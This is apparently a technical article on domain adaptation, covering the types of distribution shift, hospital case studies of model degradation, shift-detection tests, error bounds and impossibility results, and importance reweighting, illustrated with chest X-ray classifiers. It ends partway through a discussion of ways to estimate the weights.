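# Domain adaptation: refitting a machine-learning model to a new environment and showing that it is safe there

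## Moving a model to a new environment

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning concerned with making a model trained on data from one setting (the source domain) work in another (the target domain), such as a second hospital, another city or a new type of sensor. Source data come with labels, the correct answers from which the model learns. Target data often have few or none, because labelling takes time and experts. The aim is a low error rate on the target even though most or all of the labels come from the source.

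Ordinary supervised learning takes it for granted that the two settings are alike. Write x for an input, such as a chest X-ray, y for its label, such as "pneumonia", and Pₛ and Pₜ for the probability distributions of source and target. What the user cares about is the target risk of a model f,

Rₜ(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Pₜ.

Here L is a loss. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the target risk is the error rate in the target environment. Training instead reduces the average loss on a sample from the source. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) note in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that the two quantities converge when the source and target distributions are the same and the sample is large, but that this is not guaranteed when the distributions differ. How much worse the model may then do depends on what has changed, and an error bound puts a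 limit on it.

The source-only model is the original model run on target data without adaptation. It is the baseline for judging adapted models. If an adapted model does worse on the target data than the source-only model, the result is called negative transfer.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors in two ways. The first, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), multiplies how often each input occurs by the probability of each label given that input. The second, P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y), multiplies how common each class is by the probability of each input given that class. Shifts are usually named according to which factor changed.

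In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the right answer for a given input stays the same: Pₛ(x) ≠ Pₜ(x), but Pₛ(y|x) = Pₜ(y|x). For example, a hospital that takes most of its X-rays with portable bedside machines has a different mix of images from an outpatient clinic, but a radiologist would read a given X-ray the same way in both places.

In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: Pₛ(y) ≠ Pₜ(y), but Pₛ(x|y) = Pₜ(x|y). For example, more patients have pneumonia at the new hospital than at the old one, but pneumonia looks the same at both.

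In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so Pₛ(y|x) ≠ Pₜ(y|x). For example, radiologists at one hospital might label a faint shadow "pneumonia" when those at another would ignore it. Tamang and colleagues call this semantic shift and extend the term to classes absent from training, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an image of a fox.

The formal definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap because, by Bayes' rule, label shift also changes P(y|x). For example, an ambiguous film is more likely to show pneumonia where pneumonia is common. Unlike in ordinary concept shift, however, the disease looks the same and doctors apply the same standard. Only the odds have changed, and arithmetic can correct them.

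### What the new site can supply

The choice of method depends first on the data that the target can offer.

| Data at hand | Approach |
|---|---|
| Labelled target cases | Fine-tuning: continue training the existing model on them |
| Labelled source data and unlabelled target cases | Unsupervised domain adaptation: learn from the source labels while fitting the model to the target inputs |
| The trained model and unlabelled target cases, but no source data | Source-free adaptation: adjust the model using the target inputs alone |
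| Only the live stream of cases | Test-time adaptation: update the model on unlabelled cases as they arrive |
| Nothing from the target | Domain generalisation: train in advance for environments not yet seen |

Source data may be unavailable because patient records are not allowed to leave the first hospital, or because a vendor sells the model but keeps the training set. Writers define "domain adaptation" differently. Tamang and colleagues use the term only when the target data are unlabelled and classify the labelled case as transfer learning, while others call the labelled case supervised domain adaptation.

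Unlike adaptation, domain generalisation uses no target data. Its developers produce one model, whose weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) are the same at every site. Adaptation produces a different model for each site, which may fit better but needs checking each time, and that check requires target labels. A hospital with only unlabelled films can adapt a model to them but cannot count the adapted model's errors.

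### How much accuracy hospitals lose

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how well a pneumonia-detection model works on X-rays from different hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, then tested each version on X-rays that were not in its training data. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

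| Trained on | AUC on new films from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695; Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717; Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two were the single-source models' drops in Indiana, where only 39 films showed pneumonia, so the margins of error were wide.

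The jointly trained model's score of 0.931 on the mixed Mount Sinai and NIH films calls for caution, because the model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of NIH's, so a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861 on the mixture. The network could learn that rule because the hospital is easy to recognise from a film. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films, partly because it used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image.

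Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia always at 5% overall. When both halves had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new films from the two hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% in Mount Sinai's half and 0.1% in NIH's, the score rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and was 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana intervals overlap, so the fall there is uncertain, but the rise at the two hospitals is clear and did not carry over to Indiana. A model can therefore score better at the source by relying on a pattern that fails at the target.

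The data also show that shifts seldom occur alone. Rates of pneumonia differed between the hospitals, which is label shift. There was covariate shift in the images, because most Mount Sinai films came from portable machines used on inpatients, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. There was also concept shift, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a film as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. No one can tell how much of the lost accuracy each shift caused.

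The best-known case outside imaging is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a vendor of hospital record software, had supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

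In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, attributed the gap to how the model was evaluated. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Because the two figures rest on different criteria, some unknown part of the gap would probably have appeared even at Epic's own development sites, without a move to a new hospital. The hospital still matters, though. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients who had several conditions at once and more patients with cancer.

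Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital refits to its own past records before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It did better than the first version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. We don't know how much of the gain came from local refitting, because none of the four health systems tried the new version without it.

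Even after refitting, the hospitals needed different cut-offs to catch the same share of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues found that the model, whose scores run from 0 to 100, caught 60% of cases with a cut-off of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's cut-off, the model would have caught fewer cases at Michigan.

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested a chest X-ray system on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, without changing its weights or cut-off. For consolidation or opacity, the clouding of the lung that pneumonia typically causes, specificity (the share of patients without the finding whom the system correctly leaves unflagged) ranged from 73% to 92% between hospitals, so the false-positive rate was more than three times as high at one hospital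 as at another. Sensitivity, the share of true cases caught, ranged from 43% to 86%, but one hospital had only 14 positive films and the difference was not statistically significant. All the patients had also had a CT scan, so they were sicker than typical chest X-ray patients. Basar and colleagues treat the comparison between sites as exploratory. Without figures from the developer's own hospitals, it shows that performance varied between sites but not whether it fell when the system was moved.

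Some recent models lose less performance when moved. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026), five configurations trained on one public collection of chest X-rays lost between 0.9 and 2.7 percentage points of AUC on two others. This is more encouraging than the older results, but only to a limited extent, because AUC measures only ranking. A model can still rank patients correctly when all its scores have risen, but a fixed cut-off will then flag too many of them. The pneumonia models of 2018 had an extreme form of this problem. Zech and colleagues plotted predicted against observed risk, where a slope of 1 is ideal, and found slopes from 0.047 to 10.4 depending on the pair of hospitals. Anyone moving a model with a fixed cut-off therefore needs to measure sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off at the new site.

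### What an approval covers

Engineers who build safety-critical systems begin by writing down the conditions under which the system is designed to function, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD by listing its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where it matters, how often the values occur. Its example is a component for take-off that has to work at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. If there are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, the designers restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and up, and the rest of the system has to handle the lower altitudes.

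An ODD can also omit a relevant parameter. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" for data that fall inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if it listed one more parameter. At Mount Sinai, for example, the emergency department and the wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the archive held the emergency films with black and white reversed. An ODD of "frontal chest X-rays of adults" would have covered both sets of images. Zech and colleagues noticed the differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

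A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The operational design domain (ODD) defines that environment. In certification, a third party gives written assurance that a product or process meets specified requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) explains why learned models fit badly into this scheme. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, and an assessor can compare those rules with a specification. A model's rules are derived from data through training, so the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well. On that view, training on new data means reassessing much of what the assessor approved, whatever the regulator's rules about updates.

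The central difficulty of domain adaptation in any safety-critical use is that approval rests on evidence about one set of weights in one environment. Moving the model changes the environment, and adapting it changes the weights too, so the old test results describe a different model in a different place. Some of the old evidence may still apply, such as tests of the software around the model or an analysis of what follows when a doctor acts on a false alarm. There is much less reason to think the measured sensitivity still applies, and the approval usually depended on it.

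### An invented example

Suppose that a hospital has an approved classifier that flags chest X-rays for pneumonia. The hospitals and all the numbers are made up. At this source hospital 10% of the patients who have an X-ray are ill. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags. Out of 1,000 films, 100 belong to ill patients and the classifier flags 90 of them; 900 belong to healthy patients and it flags 90 of those as well. That makes 180 flags, or 18% of films:

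0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18.

Half of the flags are correct.

A second hospital installs the same classifier, with the same weights and cut-off, and it flags 34% of films. The hospital has no confirmed diagnoses yet to check the flags against. More of its patients may be ill, in which case the classifier may be working as well as before, or its scanner may make healthy lungs look cloudier, with most of the additional flags being false. Both could be true at once. The hospital also cannot detect a change in what its radiologists call pneumonia from the flag rate, because the classifier's output depends only on the film and such a change would not affect it by itself.

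## Finding out what has changed and whether unlabelled data can repair it

When a classifier that flagged 18% of films at one hospital flags 34% at another, the staff can make four comparisons, and it makes sense to start with the easiest. Without needing any diagnoses, they can compare the new site with the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), then the new films with the old ones, then the model's outputs at the two sites. Last, they can ask radiologists to label a small sample of local films and compare the model's outputs with those labels, which is slower but is the only step that measures errors.

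### Checking the written conditions first

Comparing the site with the ODD mostly means reading documents and asking colleagues. Staff need to know which X-ray machines the hospital uses, how it stores the images, whether its patients include children, and what standard its radiologists use to call a film positive. If any answer falls outside the ranges in the ODD, the approval does not cover the site, regardless of the statistics. An ODD can also omit something important, as with the reversed emergency films at Mount Sinai, so someone should look through a few dozen films.

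Some apparent shifts are mistakes in data handling, and a team that adapts its model to one trains the model to work around a bug. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts unplanned readmissions. It was trained on patients at an academic hospital, and its accuracy fell by 6.1% at a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. Their analysis pointed to one variable, the number of times a patient had visited the emergency department, and they then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, the remaining changes in the inputs caused no significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

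### Testing whether the inputs differ

A two-sample test compares a sample from each site and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

For a single number, such as the average brightness of a film, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Write Fₛ(z) for the share of source films with brightness z or less and Fₜ(z) for the same share at the target. The KS statistic is the largest gap between them at any value of z:

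KS = max |Fₛ(z) − Fₜ(z)|.

If 30% of source films but 55% of target films are darker than some value, the statistic is at least 0.25.

Images are harder to test because each one contains so many numbers. Testing each pixel separately produces false alarms by chance unless the tester uses a stricter threshold, for example by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). A test called maximum mean discrepancy compares whole images instead. It takes the average similarity between images in the same sample and subtracts the average similarity between images from different samples, so the result is close to zero when the two distributions are the same.

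In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing for a shift. They used two standard collections, of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and altered the test sets by adding noise to the images, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, or by removing images of one class. The table gives the share of these shifts that three of their methods detected.

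| Method | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the output probabilities of an ordinary image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| A classifier trained to tell source from target | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier in the last row is a domain classifier. To build one, an engineer ignores the diagnoses, labels every source film 0 and every target film 1, and trains a model on half of the films from each site. If the sites are alike, the model can do no better than 50% on the other half, and a binomial test shows whether its accuracy is higher than chance would explain. The method did badly on small samples, but it can also rank films by how confidently it assigns them to the target, and looking at the top-ranked films often reveals what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues expected the digit collection's own training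 and test images to be alike, but their tests detected a difference. Many of the top-ranked images were sixes, which the writers had slanted slightly differently in the two sets.

A negative result means little when the sample is small, because a hospital could have a very different rate of pneumonia without the test detecting it. Removing images of one class, which is a form of label shift, was among the hardest changes to detect. The best method detected it in 40% of trials with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000.

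A positive result doesn't show that the model has become worse, either. Rabanser and colleagues divided a collection of photographs of objects by camera angle, using one half of the circle as the source and the other as the target. The tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports three prediction tasks with the same average KS statistic, 0.86, whose accuracy changed by −8.7, +13.1 and +63.4 percentage points from validation data to test data. The average is a poor guide to harm because it covers every feature, whether or not the model relies on it.

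Rabanser and colleagues wrote that best practice for detecting shift in high-dimensional data such as images had yet to emerge, and Tamang and colleagues repeated this in 2025. These tests also compare two fixed samples, so a live stream of cases needs different tests.

### Comparing outputs and labelling a sample

The most successful detector in the table is also convenient because it uses the classifier's outputs, which a hospital with a classifier already has. If the hospital has kept only the yes-or-no flags, it can use a chi-squared test to compare their counts. With 1,000 films from each of the two invented hospitals, the standard error of the difference in flag rates is about 2 percentage points. The observed difference is 16 points, which is too large to be due to chance.

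In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the type of shift without labels. They combined a classifier's outputs with features from a self-supervised network, which learns from images without diagnoses. They report that the method can distinguish label shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. It does not identify concept shift, which cannot be detected by comparing images alone.

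This is a serious gap, because concept shift may be the most damaging kind. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work that found it to be the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real examples. The paper's method looks for the smallest set of features whose role in the model has to change to restore performance. It is meant for cases with few target samples, but it needs labels for them.

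With labels from both sites, an analyst can divide a loss of performance into parts. Singh and colleagues start from the average loss on inputs like x, which we can write as Zₛ(x) at the source and Zₜ(x) at the target. The change in risk is then

Rₜ(f) − Rₛ(f) = (Eₜ[Zₛ(x)] − Eₛ[Zₛ(x)]) + Eₜ[Zₜ(x) − Zₛ(x)].

The part in the large brackets is the effect of covariate shift, which keeps the source's error rate for each kind of film and changes only the mix of films. The rest, which Singh and colleagues call the effect of outcome shift, compares error rates on the same kind of film. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of films from fixed machines and 20% of films from portable ones. At a hospital where a third of films are portable, its error rate is 10%. At a hospital where half are portable, it would be 12.5% if nothing else had changed. If the error rate on a labelled sample from the second hospital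 is 16%, the new mix explains 2.5 points of the increase and changes within each kind of film explain the other 3.5. Those 3.5 points may not all be concept shift, because label shift can also contribute to them.

Average accuracy can hide larger losses in some groups. Singh and colleagues tested a model that predicts who has public health insurance. It was trained on census data from Nebraska and used in Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7% overall and by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up about half of the data. Updating the model only for that subgroup, and only with respect to demographic variables, gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 when they retrained the model for everyone, though the confidence intervals overlap.

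Finding such subgroups takes a lot of data. In one simulation, with 8,000 labelled cases from each domain, the test detected an outcome shift confined to a subgroup in only 56% of trials. Two general-purpose tests did worse, at 26% and 6%.

Credit-risk analysts face the same problem when a model gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes testing first whether a change in the composition of the portfolio explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributing what is left to concept shift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome. The order is sensible, but the last step works by elimination, so it counts any error in the earlier estimates as concept shift.

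If radiologists have time to label only a few films, the domain classifier can help choose which ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the films that it most confidently assigns to the target and checking the original model on those. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the target images. However, these films are the least like the training data, so estimating the model's overall error rate at the hospital requires a random sample instead.

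### A bound on the target error

If unlabelled films could at least set an upper limit on the model's errors at the new site, they would save a great deal of work. The best-known attempt to calculate such a limit starts with the domain classifier's error rate e.

Suppose that the domain classifier calls a fraction a of source films "target" and a fraction b of target films "source". With equal numbers from each site, e = (a + b)/2. It therefore gives the answer "target" for a share 1 − b of target films and a share a of source films, and the difference between these shares is 1 − a − b = 1 − 2e. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, double this difference to get a distance between the domains:

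proxy distance = 2(1 − 2e).

The proxy A-distance is 0 when the domain classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital would give a distance of over 1.99 between NIH and Mount Sinai, partly because of the metal tokens on the films.

Engineers still use this distance. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that imitate engineering simulations, reports values from 0.211 for the easiest shift in electric motor design to 1.995 for the hardest in heat-sink design. They calculated the distance from the simulations' true outputs, because differences in the input parameters alone can mislead about how hard a shift is. A hospital without diagnoses can't do the same, because it has only the inputs.

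The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues covers every model f in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled films grows, it is

Rₜ(f) ≤ Rₛ(f) + ½d + λ.

Rₛ(f) is the model's error rate at the source, which the developers have measured.

Any two models in the class give different answers on some share of the films, and that share can differ between the source and the target. The divergence d is twice the largest such difference for any pair of models in the class.

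The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class can achieve. It is small only if some model does well at both sites.

The proof is short. Let f* be the model that achieves the joint error.

1. At the target, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where f and f* disagree, so Rₜ(f) is at most Rₜ(f*) plus their rate of disagreement at the target.
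2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement at the source.
3. At the source, f and f* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most Rₛ(f) + Rₛ(f*) of the films.

Adding these up gives Rₛ(f) + ½d + Rₛ(f*) + Rₜ(f*), and the last two terms are λ.

We can now put in the numbers of the invented example. Out of 1,000 films at the source hospital, the classifier misses 10 ill patients and wrongly flags 90 healthy ones, so its source error is 0.10. If a domain classifier tells the two hospitals apart with an error of e = 0.10, the proxy distance is 2(1 − 0.20) = 1.6. Half of that is 0.8, and the bound becomes

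Rₜ(f) ≤ 0.10 + 0.80 + λ = 0.90 + λ.

A ceiling of 90% is almost useless, because a coin toss has an error rate of 50%. For the ceiling to fall to 20%, even with λ at zero, the domain classifier would have to be wrong at least 45% of the time, which means the two hospitals' films would have to be nearly indistinguishable.

Even the 90% is not strictly guaranteed, because the proxy distance tends to underestimate the theorem's divergence. The divergence is defined over disagreements between pairs of models, which is a larger set of possibilities than the answers of one domain classifier. Training may also fail to find the best domain classifier. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the divergence, which Ben-David and colleagues note is intractable to compute even for linear classifiers.

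The distance between domains can help compare sources of training data. On Amazon reviews, classifiers that told positive reviews from negative ones made more errors when they were trained on product types further from the target. A hospital choosing between several source models could use the distance to rank them roughly.

The joint error is harder to estimate than the divergence because it includes a model's error on the target, which nobody can calculate without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels to estimate the joint error accurately would not need to adapt a source model. For the reviews, they assumed the joint error was negligible because words of praise are much the same for books and kitchenware.

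The radiology example is less reassuring. Suppose the two hospitals' radiologists would disagree about a group of films that makes up 15% of the films at each site. Any single model must then be wrong on each of these films at one site or the other, so λ is at least 0.15. The unlabelled films would look the same if the radiologists agreed on everything. Training can reduce the divergence by changing the features the model uses, but *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the model still fails at the target despite matched features and a low source error.

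### Why unlabelled data cannot give a general guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that neither a tighter bound nor a cleverer algorithm would remove the difficulty. The paper considered any algorithm that produces a classifier from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, however much of each it receives. It examined three common assumptions: that the divergence is small, that the joint error is small, and that only covariate shift has occurred.

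| Assumptions made | Do they guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small joint error | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small joint error | No |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |

Here, "no" means that for every algorithm and every sample size, there is a pair of domains that satisfies the assumptions and on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong at least half the time.

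Numbered points on a line can illustrate the argument for the last row. Source inputs fall only on the odd points and target inputs only on the even ones, and the points are so close together that a simple classifier cannot separate the two sets. Every odd point is labelled 0. Suppose there are two possible worlds, one where every even point is also labelled 0 and one where every even point is labelled 1. Covariate shift holds in both, because the domains share no points and so no point has two different labels. The algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it has to produce the same classifier. On every even point, that classifier is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two target error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more. Only a label from an even point could show which world is the real one.

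X-rays resemble these points because no two films are identical pixel for pixel. The assumption that the same film always gets the same answer therefore allows almost any labelling of the new films. It is useful only if similar films also get similar answers and the source contains films similar to those at the target.

The same paper shows that reweighting, which gives more weight in training to source cases that resemble the target, can either eliminate target error or cause it, given identical data. In one version of its example, inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the classifier answers 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Source inputs are spread evenly, and their labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. All the target inputs are above 0.9. Without reweighting, the best cut-off is 0.7, so the classifier answers 0 for every target input. Reweighting moves the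 cut-off to 1, so the classifier answers 1 for every target input. If the target labels are 1, as they are in that range at the source, reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to zero. If concept shift has changed them to 0, reweighting increases the error from zero to 100%.

These are worst cases, built to defeat the algorithm, and Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation works in practice. But the cases show that nobody can prove success from source labels and unlabelled target data alone without adding assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Unlabelled data can still be valuable when the assumptions hold. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings where most of the necessary data can be unlabelled target cases and the labelled source sample can be of ordinary size. It also shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the total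 amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The impossibility results rely on worst-case changes, but a hospital's scanners, diseases and admission policies change in limited ways. An engineer who knows which ways can rule out the environments that make adaptation impossible. Three kinds of assumption about these changes are most common, and each has its own drawback.

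One is overlap, meaning that every kind of film found at the target is also reasonably common at the source. If covariate shift also holds, the source's error rate for each kind of film carries over to the target, and only the mix needs correcting. Rare appearances at the source are not enough. The impossibility paper notes that its examples still work if each missing input has a tiny probability of appearing there. If a kind of film makes up 20% of the target but only one film in a source test set of 1,000, that one film is the only evidence of how the model will perform on a fifth of the new hospital's work.

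Staff can check for overlap without labels, but whole images usually fail the check because a network can often tell which hospital they came from. In practice, engineers compare a few features, such as the patient's age and the type of machine, and assume that nothing else matters. Checking that only covariate shift has occurred takes radiologists' time, since the most direct way is to have readers from both hospitals label the same films and count how often they disagree.

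Another assumption is pure label shift, meaning that the two hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, and each class looks the same at both. The target hospital can then estimate its disease rate from the model's outputs. It can also partly check the assumption without labels, because under label shift the distribution of scores at the target must be a blend of the source's distributions for ill and healthy patients. If no blend fits, the assumption is false, but a good fit doesn't confirm it, because a new scanner could happen to produce the same scores. The check is even weaker if it uses only yes-or-no flags. The source classifier flags 10% of healthy patients and 90% of ill ones, so any flag rate between 10% and 90% fits some rate of illness. To confirm label shift, the hospital needs labelled films of both ill and healthy patients from its own site.

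The most ambitious option is a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. In radiology, the disease and the scanner both influence the X-ray image, and hospital policy influences who gets an X-ray. If an engineer knows that only the scanner has changed, they can leave the relation between disease and policy as it was and focus the correction on the image. Experiments can test some of these assumptions. For example, technicians can X-ray the same test object on both hospitals' machines and compare the images without any diagnosis. But the diagram as a whole depends on expert knowledge, and Singh and colleagues chose a method that doesn't need a diagram because the true one is often unknown.

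### Two explanations for a 34% flag rate

The invented hospital shows how much depends on these assumptions. Its flag rate is

sensitivity × share ill + false-positive rate × share healthy.

The hospital has measured the total, 0.34, but does not know any of the three quantities that determine it: sensitivity, false-positive rate and the share of patients who are ill. Here are two combinations that give 0.34.

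| | More illness, same performance | More illness, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are ill | 30% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Correct flags per 1,000 films | 270 | 180 |
| False flags per 1,000 films | 70 | 160 |
| All flags per 1,000 films | 340 | 340 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 79% | 53% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 18% |

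The left-hand column shows what pure label shift would produce. In the right-hand column, the new scanner has also doubled the false-positive rate. Counting flags on a million films instead of a thousand would give a more precise estimate of the 34% flag rate, but both explanations would still fit.

Mistaking the cause can lead to the wrong repair. If the hospital assumes pure label shift, it will conclude that 30% of its patients are ill and may lower the cut-off to suit that higher rate. If the cause is actually the scanner, lowering the cut-off will add false alarms to a system that already produces too many.

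A few labels are enough to distinguish the two explanations. If radiologists and later test results establish the diagnosis for 100 randomly chosen flagged films, the hospital should find about 79 correct flags under the first explanation and 53 under the second. Chance would typically move either number by 4 or 5. Measuring sensitivity takes longer because missed patients account for only 3% to 5% of unflagged films, so a random sample of 100 would include just a handful.

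### Adapting, collecting labels, restricting use or not deploying

Adapting the model with unlabelled data makes sense when the checks suggest one kind of shift and the method's assumption about that shift is defensible. A change of scanner with the same patients and the same diagnostic standard is a good candidate. The hospital still needs some labelled films to test the adapted model.

Collecting labels is the better choice when several explanations fit, as they do here, or when radiologists at the two sites may disagree about what counts as pneumonia. With enough labels, the source data may no longer be worth using. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how to weight source and target data to minimise their bound on the target error. Using values close to those of their review data, they found that beyond about 3,130 labelled target examples the best weight for source data was zero, even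 with an unlimited supply. That number depends on the model and the distance between the domains, so a hospital should not use it to decide how many labels to collect.

Restricting use works when the problem occurs only in cases that staff can recognise in advance. If most of the unfamiliar films come from portable machines, the hospital could use the classifier only on films from fixed machines, just as the aircraft designers used their learned component only at altitudes of zero and above. The hospital would still have to measure the classifier's errors on those films.

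If a hospital can't obtain labels and a wrong answer could seriously harm a patient, it should not deploy the classifier. It would be premature for the invented hospital to rule out deployment, because it can get labels by reading 100 flagged films, which is a modest job. In the meantime, it can run the classifier in the background without showing the flags to the doctors treating patients.

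## Correcting for changed frequencies by reweighting

Sometimes a new hospital sees the same kinds of cases as the old one, but in different proportions. The source data then cover every kind of case the model will be used on, but at the wrong frequencies. Reweighting corrects for this by counting some source cases more heavily than others.

### Importance weights for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the average loss on inputs like x, Z(x), is the same at both sites. The target risk is therefore

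Rₜ(f) = Σ Pₜ(x) Z(x) = Σ Pₛ(x) · [Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)] · Z(x) = Eₛ[w(x) L(f(x), y)].

The middle step only multiplies and divides by Pₛ(x). The ratio w(x) = Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x) is the importance weight. The last expression is an average over source cases, for which the developers have labels.

The model from the previous section is wrong on 5% of films from fixed machines and 20% of films from portable ones. Films from portable machines make up a third of the source and half of the target, so each gets a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5, and each film from a fixed machine gets (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. The weighted error is 1/3 × 1.5 × 20% + 2/3 × 0.75 × 5% = 12.5%, which matches the earlier calculation from the new mix of films.

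Weighting a source test set in this way estimates the existing model's error at the target without changing the model. In 2000, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed also using the weights in the training loss, which produces a new model. This helps most when the model is too simple to fit all the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, because the weights move its unavoidable errors to inputs that are rare at the target.

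### Estimating the weights

The two densities are unknown, and estimating each one separately before dividing works badly. Density estimation is hard when inputs have many dimensions, and a small error in a small denominator becomes a large error in the ratio. Three common methods estimate the ratio directly.

The simplest uses the domain classifier. If it gives film x a probability c(x) of coming from the target, and it saw equal numbers of films from each site, then

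w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

A film with c(x) = 0.75 gets a weight of 3. The formula is exact only if the probabilities are right, and Lipton, Wang and Smola object in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) that this isn't guaranteed.

Kernel mean matching chooses the weights without estimating probabilities. It brings the weighted average of the source films as close as possible to the average of the target films across many features at once. The distance between these averages is called the maximum mean discrepancy. The computation is heavy because it uses a matrix with a row and a column for every source case. Lipton and colleagues could run a version of kernel mean matching on at most 8,000 cases when they compared it with their own method.

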